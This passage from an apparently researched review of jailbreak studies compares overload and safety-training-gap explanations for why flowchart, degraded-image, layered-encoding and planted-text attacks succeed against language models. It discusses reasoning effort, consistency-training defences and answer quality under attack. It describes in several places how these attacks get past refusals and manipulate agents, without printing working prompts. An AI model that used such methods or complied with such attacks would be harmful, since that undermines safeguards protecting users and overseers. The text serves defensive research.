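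The comparison with the frontier models mixes differences in family, size, age and safety training. Even between the two small models, the one with 11 billion parameters was much harder to attack than the one with 7 billion, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple effect of size. The only large difference in size within a family is between the two Qwen models, at 95% and 57%, and the flowcharts had been tuned to the larger one. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, also from one family, differ by only five points, and the tuning again favoured attacks on the larger model.

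The smaller models may also just have failed to read the flowcharts. An attack counted as successful only if the response answered the original request, so a model that misread the diagram would usually look safe. Suppose the small Qwen model could read 60% of the flowcharts and complied with 95% of those, while the large one could read all of them and also complied with 95%. The attack success rates would be 57% and 95%, as observed, even though both models were equally likely to comply with a request they could read. Separate reading tests would settle this. So would the small models' refusal rates, because a model that falls back on its safety training should refuse, while one that could not read the flowchart should give a rambling answer.

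### Do the ablations separate overload from a gap?

Luo and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or change one part of an attack to see how much it matters. Adding an unrelated photo to the reworded text slightly lowered the average success rate, from 51.7% to 47.8%. They take this to mean that the flowcharts do more than distract the model. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out weak safety training on images, because the request in this test was still in ordinary text, where safety training is strongest.

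The picture of text is a better control because it moves the request into an image without adding a diagram. Its average success rate was 53.0%, almost the same as for ordinary text. So on average, these models' safety training covered pictures of text about as well as text, although Qwen did much worse with the picture and Claude much better. A general weakness on images is therefore not enough to explain the flowcharts' success. A narrower gap could still explain it, since safety training may include plenty of harmful text in pictures but hardly any harmful flowcharts.

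Another experiment, using 50 of the requests, shortened the flowcharts from about 40 boxes to ten or fewer. The success rate fell by 2 to 4 points for four models and by 14 points for GPT-5, but rose from 80% to 100% for Claude. Overload does not easily explain Claude's increase, because a simpler diagram should leave more capacity for safety. Luo and colleagues suggest that removing side branches made the harmful part of the flowchart easier to see, which would mean that Claude complied more when it understood more.

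Success fell sharply only at five boxes or fewer, to between 24% and 53%, on 30 requests that they had selected by hand. They see this as evidence of a threshold, and for GPT-5 they define an index of complexity:

complexity = number of links × log₂(number of boxes)

A flowchart with ten boxes and ten links has a complexity of about 33, and one with 40 of each about 213. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 43% of the time when complexity was below 20, 58% between 20 and 40, and 94% to 96% in every higher range, including above 200. Either overload or a gap in safety training could produce this jump, the latter because a request split across three or four boxes is closer to an ordinary sentence than one split across ten. If overload is the cause, it is a little surprising that the rate stays flat above 40, though a rate of 95% has little room to rise.

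The results for image quality are clearer. Blurring the flowcharts should add to the load as long as the model can still read them. At a quarter of the original resolution, the attack succeeded less often on all six models. Five of them had started too close to 100% to show much of an increase, but the attack's success rate on Claude had started at 80%, and it fell by 30 points. Claude did not become less safe when the images were harder to read, probably because it had more trouble finding the request.

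### Looking inside the models

Luo and colleagues support the overload explanation with measurements of attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. They treated attention to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, as a sign of safety awareness. When the models processed flowcharts, this attention fell to nearly zero, while the image received up to six times as much attention as the system prompt.

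An image contains many tokens and a system prompt may contain few, so a harmless flowchart could easily produce the same imbalance. The paper includes harmless flowcharts among its controls but emphasises the comparison with text. A model can also refuse without attending to its system prompt, because safety training changes the model itself.

A more serious problem is that they made these measurements on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, the two models they say are too weak to become overloaded. Llama showed all the supposed symptoms of overload, yet it resisted the attack 84% of the time. Either these symptoms don't indicate overload, or overload does little to make a model comply.

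The spread of attention doesn't help either. In Qwen, attention to the flowcharts was unusually concentrated in the early layers (stages of processing) and later became more dispersed. Luo and colleagues treat both as consequences of overload. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* also uses the spread of attention as an index of load, and its correlational evidence suggests that overloaded models concentrate too much on the task. If both high and low concentration can indicate overload, the measure can't show whether a model is overloaded.

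Luo and colleagues' remaining measurements fit mismatched generalization at least as well as they fit overload. The models' internal representations of the flowcharts clustered apart from those of ordinary harmful requests and barely activated the pattern that normally accompanies refusal. Luo and colleagues describe this cluster as lying in a region that safety training covers weakly, which is the same explanation Wei and colleagues give.

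### Crowding out safety reasoning

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, April 2026) makes a similar argument about text. It reports that combining three demands in one prompt (fill in a fixed layout, play an expert and rate its own answer) raised attack success against gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% to 71.4%. The paper argues that reasoning resources are finite, so complex tasks leave less for thinking about safety.

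They inferred this from the success rates rather than measuring it. The model writes out its reasoning, so they could have counted how often it considered safety under each condition, but they don't report this. They also cite the same result as support for mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to handle each demand separately but not the combination. Both explanations are possible, and the success rate alone can't distinguish between them.

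The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because they count the seven categories of harm rather than the 70 prompts in them. The attack succeeded in one category with a single demand and in five with all three. If the categories are independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. Two of the demands together already succeeded in five categories, so adding the third increased the load but not the number of categories in which the attack succeeded.

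*Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) varied load more directly. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 21.5% of short prompts with a single goal and 4.0% of long prompts with several parts and redundant context, which fits the overload explanation. But the long prompts were also less like typical safety training prompts, so gaps in that training could also explain the drop. Fewer refusals also need not mean more harmful answers, as Bin Safi's small Qwen model showed.

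Refusal can also fail after a model has recognised the harm. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore analyses recognition and refusal as separate components, and observes that removing refusal does not always produce the same amount of harmful help. Most supporters of the overload explanation describe overload as a failure of recognition, so an experiment would have to measure recognition separately from refusal to show that overload happens.

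### A test with harmless tasks

Researchers can use harmless tasks to study load separately from safety training. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked whether models get worse at mathematics when they have to write their solutions in a rigid, machine-readable format. If models were less accurate with the format than with a short instruction to think step by step, the format itself might not be the cause, because its instructions were more than twenty times as long and required more analysis.

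Fan therefore added an information-matched control, a long plain-prose instruction that asked for the same analysis as the rigid format but let the model answer in ordinary text. Comparing the short instruction with this control shows the effect of the extra demands, while comparing the control with the rigid format shows the effect of the format itself.

On 100 hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with the short instruction, the prose and the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7%, 80.7% and 52.5% respectively, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%. On easy school problems, no format made a statistically significant difference to any model.

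The losses fell on weaker models and harder tasks, as overload predicts, but most of Haiku's loss came from the limit on response length. Haiku hit that limit in 49% of cases, and its accuracy recovered to 84.0% when the limit was quadrupled. That is slightly better than its accuracy with plain prose under the original limit, so there is little sign that the format itself reduces accuracy once Haiku has enough room. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and hardly improved when it was raised, so the best evidence of competition for capacity comes from a single model.

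The results for strong models are not entirely stable either. Sonnet originally scored 93% on the most complex format, but it scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company was serving the model.

Letting the models reason freely first and format the answer afterwards recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that doing two things at once can reduce accuracy. But the load in this study came from writing the output, whereas in StructBreak it comes from reading the input, and the study measured mathematical accuracy, not refusal. It does give a reason to doubt that overload makes *stronger* models more vulnerable, because wherever load had an effect, the weaker models usually lost the most accuracy.

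The study also provides a method that would improve StructBreak, the information-matched control. DeepSeek-R1 turned each reworded request into dozens of connected boxes, so the flowchart contained material that the reworded text did not. The difference between 51.7% and 92.0% therefore reflects both the diagram and the added content. An information-matched control would give the model everything in the boxes, and the links between them, as plain prose. If the prose succeeded nearly as often as the flowchart, the diagram itself would account for little of the difference.

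### The same words, but harder to read

Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, came closer to testing how overload affects safety. They turned 770 harmful prompts, all framed as role-play, into images of text at nine resolutions, and separately measured how accurately models could transcribe them. Changing the resolution made the text easier or harder to read without changing the words.

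Attack success was near zero when the text was illegible, peaked at intermediate resolutions and fell again when the text was sharp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave a harmful answer to prompts in ordinary text, but at its most vulnerable resolution it gave one 42.9% of the time, even though it could transcribe 92% of the characters. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 12.7% to 32.5%. These models could read most of the text, so illegibility doesn't explain why they failed to refuse.

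Song and colleagues favour the overload explanation. They trained simple classifiers to detect harmful text from the activity in each layer of a model. With sharp images, the classifiers detected harm in early layers, but with degraded images they did so only in later ones. This is the most direct evidence that difficult reading delays the recognition of harm. However, the model may just need more layers to work out what blurry words mean, so the delay isn't evidence that reading and recognition compete for capacity.

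They also argue against a gap in safety training, because a two-dimensional map of the model's internal representations showed degraded and sharp images mixed together. Such a map discards most of the information in those representations and can't show what the safety training contained. Blurry harmful text is surely rarer in training than sharp harmful text.

One of their experiments counts against the version of overload that StructBreak relies on, in which image tokens draw attention away from safety. Sharp images contain far more tokens than degraded ones, so they should have been more dangerous, but they were much safer. Padding the degraded images until they had about as many tokens as the sharp ones also made little difference, so image size does not explain why the degraded images were more dangerous. For the larger of two Qwen3-VL models, attacks succeeded 67.4% of the time with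 the original degraded images, 69.4% with the padded ones and 35.1% with the sharp ones.

They propose having the model transcribe the text, assess whether it is harmful and only then respond. This cut the attack's success rate on the same Qwen model from 67.4% to about 4%, and caused no false refusals on 300 harmless document questions. Both explanations predict this improvement, because transcription makes the second step easier and also turns an unusual input into ordinary text. The model was also explicitly told to consider safety, which it had not been before. Luo and colleagues tried a similar instruction, asking models to summarise a flowchart's intent and judge it before answering, but this lowered StructBreak's success rate by only 15 percentage points on average. Writing out the exact words may explain the difference, though the attacks and models differed too much to be sure.

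The same study has a better comparison of model sizes than StructBreak does. Two Qwen3-VL reasoning models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, transcribed degraded text about equally well, at 95% and 97% of characters. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time on the smaller model and 67% on the larger one, a difference that overload predicts but the paradox does not. This is only one pair, and the larger model uses about 22 billion of its parameters for any given token, so even here it's debatable which has more capacity.

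### What training can change

If the main problem is a gap in safety training, filling the gap should reduce attack success without making the model much less capable. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tried this on five open reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They used consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a disguised request the same way as the plain one.

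They used about 100 pairs of requests per model. Each pair consisted of a plainly worded harmful request and a disguised version that had worked on the original model. First, they recorded the original model's internal activity as it finished reading the plain request. Then they gave the disguised version to the model in training and adjusted it until its activity matched the recording. In symbols, the training minimises

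the sum over layers and positions of ‖*h*(disguised) − *h*₀(plain)‖²

where *h*₀ is the activity of the original model and *h* that of the model in training. The positions are the last few tokens before the model begins to reason, usually about six, because these are the only ones that the two prompts share. They also trained on 100 ordinary harmless instructions to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

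The table compares each model before and after training. The fixed attacks were disguised requests that the models had not seen in training. For the adaptive attacks, Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each target and gave it 40 attempts per request. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

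| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12% → 5% | 94% → 1% | 83% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 80% → 75% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63% → 2% | 100% → 14% | 61% → 57% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74% → 11% | 88% → 33% | 70% → 67% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% → 1% | 97% → 0% | 76% → 70% |

After a small amount of training, Qwen3-8B went from losing to the adaptive attacker on every request to losing on none. It could still answer three quarters of the exam questions, and a five-point loss of accuracy can't plausibly explain such a large drop in vulnerability. Competence alone therefore can't have made the model vulnerable.

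Greater competence may still make models more vulnerable where safety training has not kept up. Wei and colleagues made this point when they called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. On this view, a stronger model could be easier to protect because it can generalise better from the same examples. The two Qwen3 models provide limited evidence for this. They were equally vulnerable before training, but afterwards the adaptive attacker succeeded on 14% of requests against the smaller model and none against the larger.

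The training method matters too. Shah and colleagues compared their method, which trains on the model's internal activity, with one that trains the model to reproduce its full response to the plain request, including the reasoning. The second method left Qwen3-8B with an adaptive success rate of 30%. They then replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that led towards compliance. The models trained on internal activity still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of those trained on full responses often complied. With training on internal activity, the refusal seems to be determined before the model starts to reason.

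This is limited evidence about structured attacks. The method was much weaker against adaptive prompt injections, which still succeeded on 37% to 96% of test examples after training. The exam also can't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests that resemble the disguised ones. And training on one kind of attack may leave a model vulnerable to others. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because its developer had trained it to, but at least one other attack worked for each of their 32 requests.

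Most importantly, the disguised requests were rewordings in ordinary English, which needed no decoding and put little load on the model. The results therefore can't rule out overload in attacks that need decoding. This kind of training may also be poorly suited to requests in layered codes. If the model has to write out several steps to decode a request, the request won't yet be decoded at the positions where the training takes effect. The model might then learn to refuse anything that looks like a code. A good test would train a model on some codes and diagrams, attack it with others, and check that it still answers harmless questions in both sets.

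## Reasoning longer before answering: the same model at different settings

A reasoning setting changes how much a model works out before answering but leaves its training alone. Comparing a model with itself at different settings avoids many of the problems of comparing models from different companies, because the developer, size, pre-training data and most of the safety training should stay the same. Keeping safety training mostly constant matters because it can make a model refuse more often without changing its abilities much.

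With *d* for the decoding rate and *c* for compliance once decoded, switching reasoning on changes attack success by roughly

*d*₁ × *c*₁ − *d*₀ × *c*₀

where 1 stands for reasoning on and 0 for reasoning off. In a plain-English attack the model understands the request either way. Both decoding rates are then close to 1, and the comparison shows only whether reasoning makes the model more or less willing to comply. In a coded attack, reasoning may raise decoding and lower compliance at the same time, so attack success can move in either direction. If reasoning generally makes models more careful, it should protect them against plain attacks and may expose them to coded ones. Much of the evidence doesn't fit this prediction.

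### What else changes with the setting

When users turn reasoning on or off, they can't always tell whether the same model is answering. A company may send requests with reasoning to one model and requests without it to another, or attach different standing instructions to each. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack on GPT-5 succeeded 99.0% of the time without reasoning and 33.7% of the time at low reasoning effort. It also reports exactly 99.0% for GPT-5 Chat, which it lists as a separate model. The drop may therefore come from comparing two models.

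Even with a single model, the two modes can differ in more than the amount of reasoning. A developer trains each mode on its own examples and may include more refusals in one than in the other. A model that normally reasons may also behave oddly if forced to answer immediately. Reasoning also makes the output longer, which gives a judge more text in which to find something harmful.

A higher effort setting does not always make a model reason more. In Hoang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 55 tokens of reasoning at low effort, 484 at medium and 3,843 at high, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 120 at every setting. The success rate of attacks on Claude stayed between 93.7% and 96.2%, but this is little evidence that reasoning makes no difference, because the amount of reasoning barely changed.

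### OpenAI's study of January 2025

In an early and unusually broad study of this kind at OpenAI, Zaremba and colleagues varied how much reasoning they asked for from o1-preview and o1-mini, two models from 2024, and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models to resist the attacks or warn them about the attacks, so any improvement had to come from the extra computation.

Much of the study used arithmetic problems instead of harmful requests, which left no doubt about whether an attack had succeeded. The researchers told the model to ignore a marked stretch of text and solve the problem outside it. The attacker controlled the marked text and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. When the attacker's resources were fixed, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

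The multiplication attack showed the initial rise mentioned earlier. It failed when the model reasoned very little, became more successful with somewhat more reasoning, and failed again with even more. The threshold argument applies here too, even without a secret code, because the model had to be able to do the attacker's task before anyone could trick it into doing it.

They also hired 40 people to get o1-preview to break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The testers did not know which of five levels of computation the model was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, which the researchers then tried at the other four.

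| Measure | Level 1 (least computation) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most computation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. The three middle levels look the same, which isn't surprising with only 20 successes at each. The bottom row probably overstates the benefit of longer reasoning. The lowest and highest levels were each tested on prompts that had beaten the other four. If a model that reasons for longer takes a stronger prompt to beat, the lowest level was tested on stronger prompts, since those had beaten the higher levels.

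Extra computation did not clearly help when another language model could reword the harmful requests. That attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of computation. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent, the model gave general information that its rules might allow, and the automatic grader still counted the answer as harmful. This explanation is plausible, and their examples support it, but it limits what the study shows. The clearest gains came from tasks with an obvious right answer, which many real requests don't have.

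An attacker can also target the reasoning process. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and become easier to mislead, though it worked less well on o1-preview. They also found that, at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in a typical case.

That finding is compatible with a benefit from higher settings, because a confusing prompt can cause both long reasoning and a bad answer. To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers therefore have to change the setting and keep the prompts the same, rather than sort a model's responses by length.

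### Codes, puzzles and attacks on the reasoning stage

*Three Minds, One Legend*, which hid harmful requests under one to six layers of encoding, provides the main evidence that reasoning can backfire on coded inputs. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet less vulnerable to requests with one layer but more vulnerable to those with two or more, and attack success peaked at three layers instead of two. With or without reasoning, the model recovered fewer of the hidden requests as each layer was added.

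This pattern can appear even if reasoning makes the model *more* likely to refuse every request it decodes, so it does not establish that reasoning weakened the model's refusals on the harder inputs. In this invented example, each cell is the decoding rate multiplied by the rate of compliance once decoded.

| Layers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 | 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.20 |
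| 2 | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 | 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.04 | 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.38 |

In every row, the model complies with a smaller share of the requests it decodes when reasoning is on. With one layer, it could already decode nearly everything without reasoning, so the lower compliance reduces attack success. With two or more, reasoning lets it decode so many more requests that attack success rises anyway, and the peak moves from two layers to three. Real refusals may still have weakened. Testing this would require estimating the compliance rate on decoded requests separately for each mode, preferably on more than one model.

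*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* tested GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, using an attack that puts a long harmless puzzle before the harmful request. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. Success did not rise steadily with effort, although one might expect it to if more reasoning overloaded the model. The test used only 50 prompts, so these differences could easily be chance, but a real effect of ten points in either direction is also possible.

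The much larger rise that *Fortune* reported, from 27% to 80%, matches a pilot experiment in the same paper on a small open model, s1-32B. The model complied with 27% of harmful instructions when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% with its natural amount of reasoning, and 80% when a prompt encouraged long reasoning. Asking a model to work through a harmful instruction at length may itself encourage compliance, so the longer reasoning may not account for the whole rise.

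*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) also found that extra effort didn't help. It tested attacks aimed at the stage where a model reasons about safety, and two of them succeeded against the gpt-oss models more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort. If an attack bypasses or redirects a model's safety reasoning, more reasoning doesn't restore it.

### Planted text and steering

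Most tests of the newer models instead pair a harmless user request with an attack hidden in the material the model reads. These tests measure whether the model keeps doing what its user asked, not whether it refuses.

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on decisions with a fixed list of answers, such as where to route a complaint. An attacker added text to the evidence to try to force each wrong answer in turn. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Luna through an ordinary chat interface. "Full control" means the attacker could force every wrong answer on the list, each in a separate attempt.

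| Reasoning effort | Chosen wrong answer obtained | Full control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 45.2% |
| Low | 61.3% | 36.0% |
| High | 59.9% | 33.1% |

These rates cover only decisions that the model got right without an attack. The researchers searched for new attack text at each effort level, so the improvement isn't just due to old attacks failing to transfer. But the model was still very easy to manipulate even with reasoning.

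How much reasoning helps may depend on the kind of text that attackers plant. A model that reasons can notice that a command in a customer's complaint has no authority over it, but it has more trouble noticing that a record in the evidence is false, because it can't check. Among Birur and colleagues' simplest attacks, a claim that someone had already made the decision was up to 57 times as successful as a direct command. The totals for each level of reasoning effort combine both kinds of text, so they don't show which kind reasoning helped the model resist.

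Nearly all of the benefit came from going from no reasoning to low effort. Going from low to high effort reduced attack success by only 1.4 points. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small change with GPT-5.6 Terra working as an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks). A specially trained attacker hid instructions in what the agent read. The attacks succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at middle effort and 17.6% at high effort. When the attacker had ten tries, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%.

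Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against the middle setting and did not retrain it for the others. If the attacker had learned tricks that worked only on that setting, it should have succeeded most often there, but it didn't. The trend did not fully hold on tasks involving code repositories, where attacks succeeded slightly more often at high effort than at middle effort. The effect of reasoning effort is also tiny compared with the difference between models. The same attacker succeeded 69.6% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, a less robust model from the same generation.

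Reasoning may still help against planted instructions despite these two results. If a little reasoning provides most of the benefit, a study that starts at low effort can miss it. But more reasoning made a large difference in a third setting, where the task itself required much more work.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built simulated online marketplaces that steer shoppers towards certain products through familiar commercial methods, such as sponsored listings, urgent messages and prices that omit part of the cost until late in the purchase. In each task, exactly one product best meets the user's request. The researchers also ran the same tasks without the steering to check whether the model could solve them at all.

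On the general shopping tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort bought the best product every time without steering, but only 51.7% of the time with it. At high effort, Sol bought the best product 90.0% of the time despite the steering, so the extra reasoning recovered about four fifths of the loss. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3%.

Li and colleagues distinguish steering from an attack, because these sites work as their owners intend and nobody is trying to take over the model. With steering, a patient shopper can also still find the facts by looking past the sponsored listings and checking the full price, whereas a model that reads a forged record may have nothing to check it against. That could explain why reasoning helped so much here.

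High reasoning effort did not protect Sol from steering in a harder version with a longer search, across 2,112 products on 88 pages. Sol bought the best product 90% of the time without steering, but never in 50 attempts with steering. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. How a model uses its reasoning can evidently matter more than how much it reasons, since Sol's success rate rose from 0% to 80% when the researchers made it write down the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying.

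### Plain requests and opposite results

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found that turning on thinking made two small models more vulnerable to jailbreaks that need no decoding. If reasoning always made models more careful, it should help most clearly with these jailbreaks. They tested the models on 520 harmful requests, first unaltered and then combined with six jailbreaks, mostly role-play and instructions about how to reply.

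| Model | Safe answers without a jailbreak, thinking off → on | Safe answers under jailbreaks, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% → 97.3% | 75.6% → 52.0% |
| Pangu-7B | 99.8% → 75.0% | 84.3% → 42.1% |

The figures for Pangu need some caution. Without a jailbreak and with thinking on, it refused 86.2% of the requests, but the judge rated only 75.0% of its answers safe, so at least 11% of its answers counted as both refusals and unsafe. The judge may have rated these answers unsafe because of the reasoning before the final refusal. That could account for nearly half of the drop without a jailbreak, but the drop is so large that it probably has other causes too.

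Thinking made Qwen3-8B less safe under jailbreaks, but a short instruction reduced the gap from about 24 percentage points to 8. When Wang and colleagues told the model that it was a safe assistant and should refuse harmful requests, it gave safe answers 98.8% of the time with thinking off and 90.8% with thinking on. The model was evidently able to refuse most of these requests while reasoning.

Hoang and colleagues' comparison is particularly useful because they used the same attack on several models at different settings. The attack exploits a model's ability to recognise unsafe text. They ran it on 520 harmful requests.

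| Model | Settings compared | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | None → low → medium → high | 98.7% → 91.2% → 6.9% → 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | Low → medium and high | 33.7% → about 51.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Thinking off → on | 98.8% → 76.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Thinking off → on | 43.5% → 95.2% |

Reasoning almost eliminated the attack's success on gpt-oss-20b but more than doubled it on Qwen 3.6. Hoang and colleagues attribute the drop to OpenAI's training, which teaches the gpt-oss models to recall safety rules and reason about them before answering. At higher reasoning efforts, the models' written reasoning did mention such rules, even though the prompt didn't. This explanation fits the data well, but the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this attack on two versions of one model trained with and without this kind of safety reasoning.

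GPT-5 doesn't fit that explanation well. Hoang and colleagues say OpenAI trained it in a similar way, yet it became more vulnerable when its reasoning effort was raised above low. The wording of the attack may be part of the reason. At low effort, two shortened versions of the prompt succeeded against GPT-5 61% and 66% of the time, compared with 34% for the full version. Cutting part of the prompt increased the success rate more than raising the effort did, so effort might well have a different effect with another wording.

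The gpt-oss result also differs from that of Chen and colleagues, who found no benefit from extra effort on the same models, probably because the attacks were different. Safety reasoning can protect a model only if the attack leaves that reasoning intact.

### Similar models instead of the same one

Researchers can't always switch reasoning on and off in one model. *Weakest Link in the Chain* instead compared three reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 with three similar models that don't reason. It used 35 test attacks in seven categories. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the non-reasoning models.

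That small advantage depends on the averaging method. Nearly half of the 35 attacks belonged to a single family of role-play prompts. Weighting the seven categories equally reverses the result, to about 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. The individual categories are therefore more informative than the average.

| Category | Models without reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
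| Automatically generated jailbreaks | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Requests with an adversarial ending | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play prompts | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Hidden terminal commands | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Requests for harmful web code | 33.1% | 4.4% |

Reasoning models did better when the harm was fairly obvious, as in requests for malware. They did much worse on the automatically generated jailbreaks, though not in all three pairs. For DeepSeek's models, these jailbreaks succeeded 3.7% of the time without reasoning and 81.5% with it. For the Llama pair, the success rate fell from 48.1% without reasoning to 25.9% with it. The percentages in this category are all multiples of 1/27, so each is probably based on only 27 responses, but an increase from 1 in 27 to 22 in 27 is far too large to be chance.

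The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so these comparisons can't isolate its effect. DeepSeek's two models have the same size and architecture, but one received substantial extra training. The Qwen pair consists of a coding model and a reasoning model. The Llama pair consists of a model from Meta and a smaller one from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's additional training, alone or together with reasoning, could explain why that pair's results were often the opposite of the others'.

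### Does heavy parsing predict the direction?

The next table lists the experiments that varied a single model's reasoning setting, sorted by how much decoding the input required. In the marketplace experiments, "failures" are purchases of the wrong product. In those with human testers, they are the share of the testers' attempts that succeeded. In the rest, they are successful attacks or unsafe answers.

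| Type of input | Decoding required | Model | Failures, less → more reasoning | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks written by people | Varied | o1-preview | 9% → 4% | Better |
| Mostly role-play jailbreaks | Little or none | Qwen3-8B | 24% → 48% | Worse |
| Mostly role-play jailbreaks | Little or none | Pangu-7B | 16% → 58% | Worse |
| Instructions hidden in an agent's material | Little or none | GPT-5.6 Terra | 19.4% → 17.6% | Slightly better |
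| Text added to evidence | Little or none | GPT-6 Luna | 76.5% → 59.9% | Better |
| Marketplace steering | None, but much comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% → 10% | Better |
| Attack on safety judgement | Little | gpt-oss-20b | 98.7% → 0.2% | Better |
| Attack on safety judgement | Little | Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% → 95.2% | Worse |
| Request after a long puzzle | Long reasoning, but no code | GPT-5-mini | 72% → 68% | Unclear |
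| One layer of encoding | Some | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lower with reasoning | Better |
| Two or more layers | Heavy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Higher with reasoning | Worse |

Whether an input needs heavy parsing predicts the direction of reasoning's effect within the Claude experiment, the only one here that varied both the amount of decoding and the reasoning setting. It predicts very little across experiments. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B and Pangu-7B less safe on inputs that needed no decoding. The attack on safety judgement had opposite effects on two models, so the type of input can't determine the direction by itself.

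What the model has learned to do while reasoning seems more important. Extra steps can make a model much safer if it uses them to consider whether it should answer, but may make it less safe if it uses them to work out how to satisfy the user. This would explain the contrast between gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3.6, and why Sol improved once the researchers gave it a better shopping procedure. It remains a hypothesis because most of these studies did not measure what the reasoning contained.

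The evidence on structured attacks in particular therefore comes from one model from early 2025. A better experiment would give several current models the same requests in plain English and in codes of increasing difficulty, with reasoning on and off. It would also measure how well each model decodes harmless text at each setting, and record how many tokens of reasoning the model actually wrote. The researchers would need to search for new attacks at each setting, as Birur and colleagues did, because a prompt developed against a model at one setting may fail at another for reasons that have little to do with safety.

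## Answering competently under attack: how much ability a jailbreak costs

A model that understands a harmful request and goes along with it can still give the attacker a bad answer. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts responses to jailbreaks into five kinds: successes, refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers and incorrect answers. Structured attacks are especially likely to produce poor answers, because the model has to decode the input, follow odd instructions about how to reply and solve the attacker's problem in the same response. Better reasoning should help with all of these tasks, so it benefits the attacker most plainly at the answering step, rather than in understanding the request or going along with it.

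### Willing but less able

Souly and colleagues became suspicious of published success rates after trying to reproduce one. An earlier paper had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed part of a response that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent text, with no usable information about explosives.

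Jailbreaks may make models less capable as well as more willing. A low score from an ordinary model can't show this, because the model may still be partly refusing. Two experiments therefore tested the idea where willingness hardly mattered. The first applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, an open model without safety training that answers such requests anyway. The second applied jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

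A jailbreak can make a model's answers much less accurate. In the first version of the study, Souly and colleagues found that one common code cut GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU from 78% to 35%, when guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Dolphin scored close to zero on the harder codes because it was below the decoding threshold and couldn't read them. But its answers also got worse when a jailbreak asked for a poem first, an instruction it had no trouble understanding, so failed decoding explains only part of the drop.

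### Putting a number on the loss

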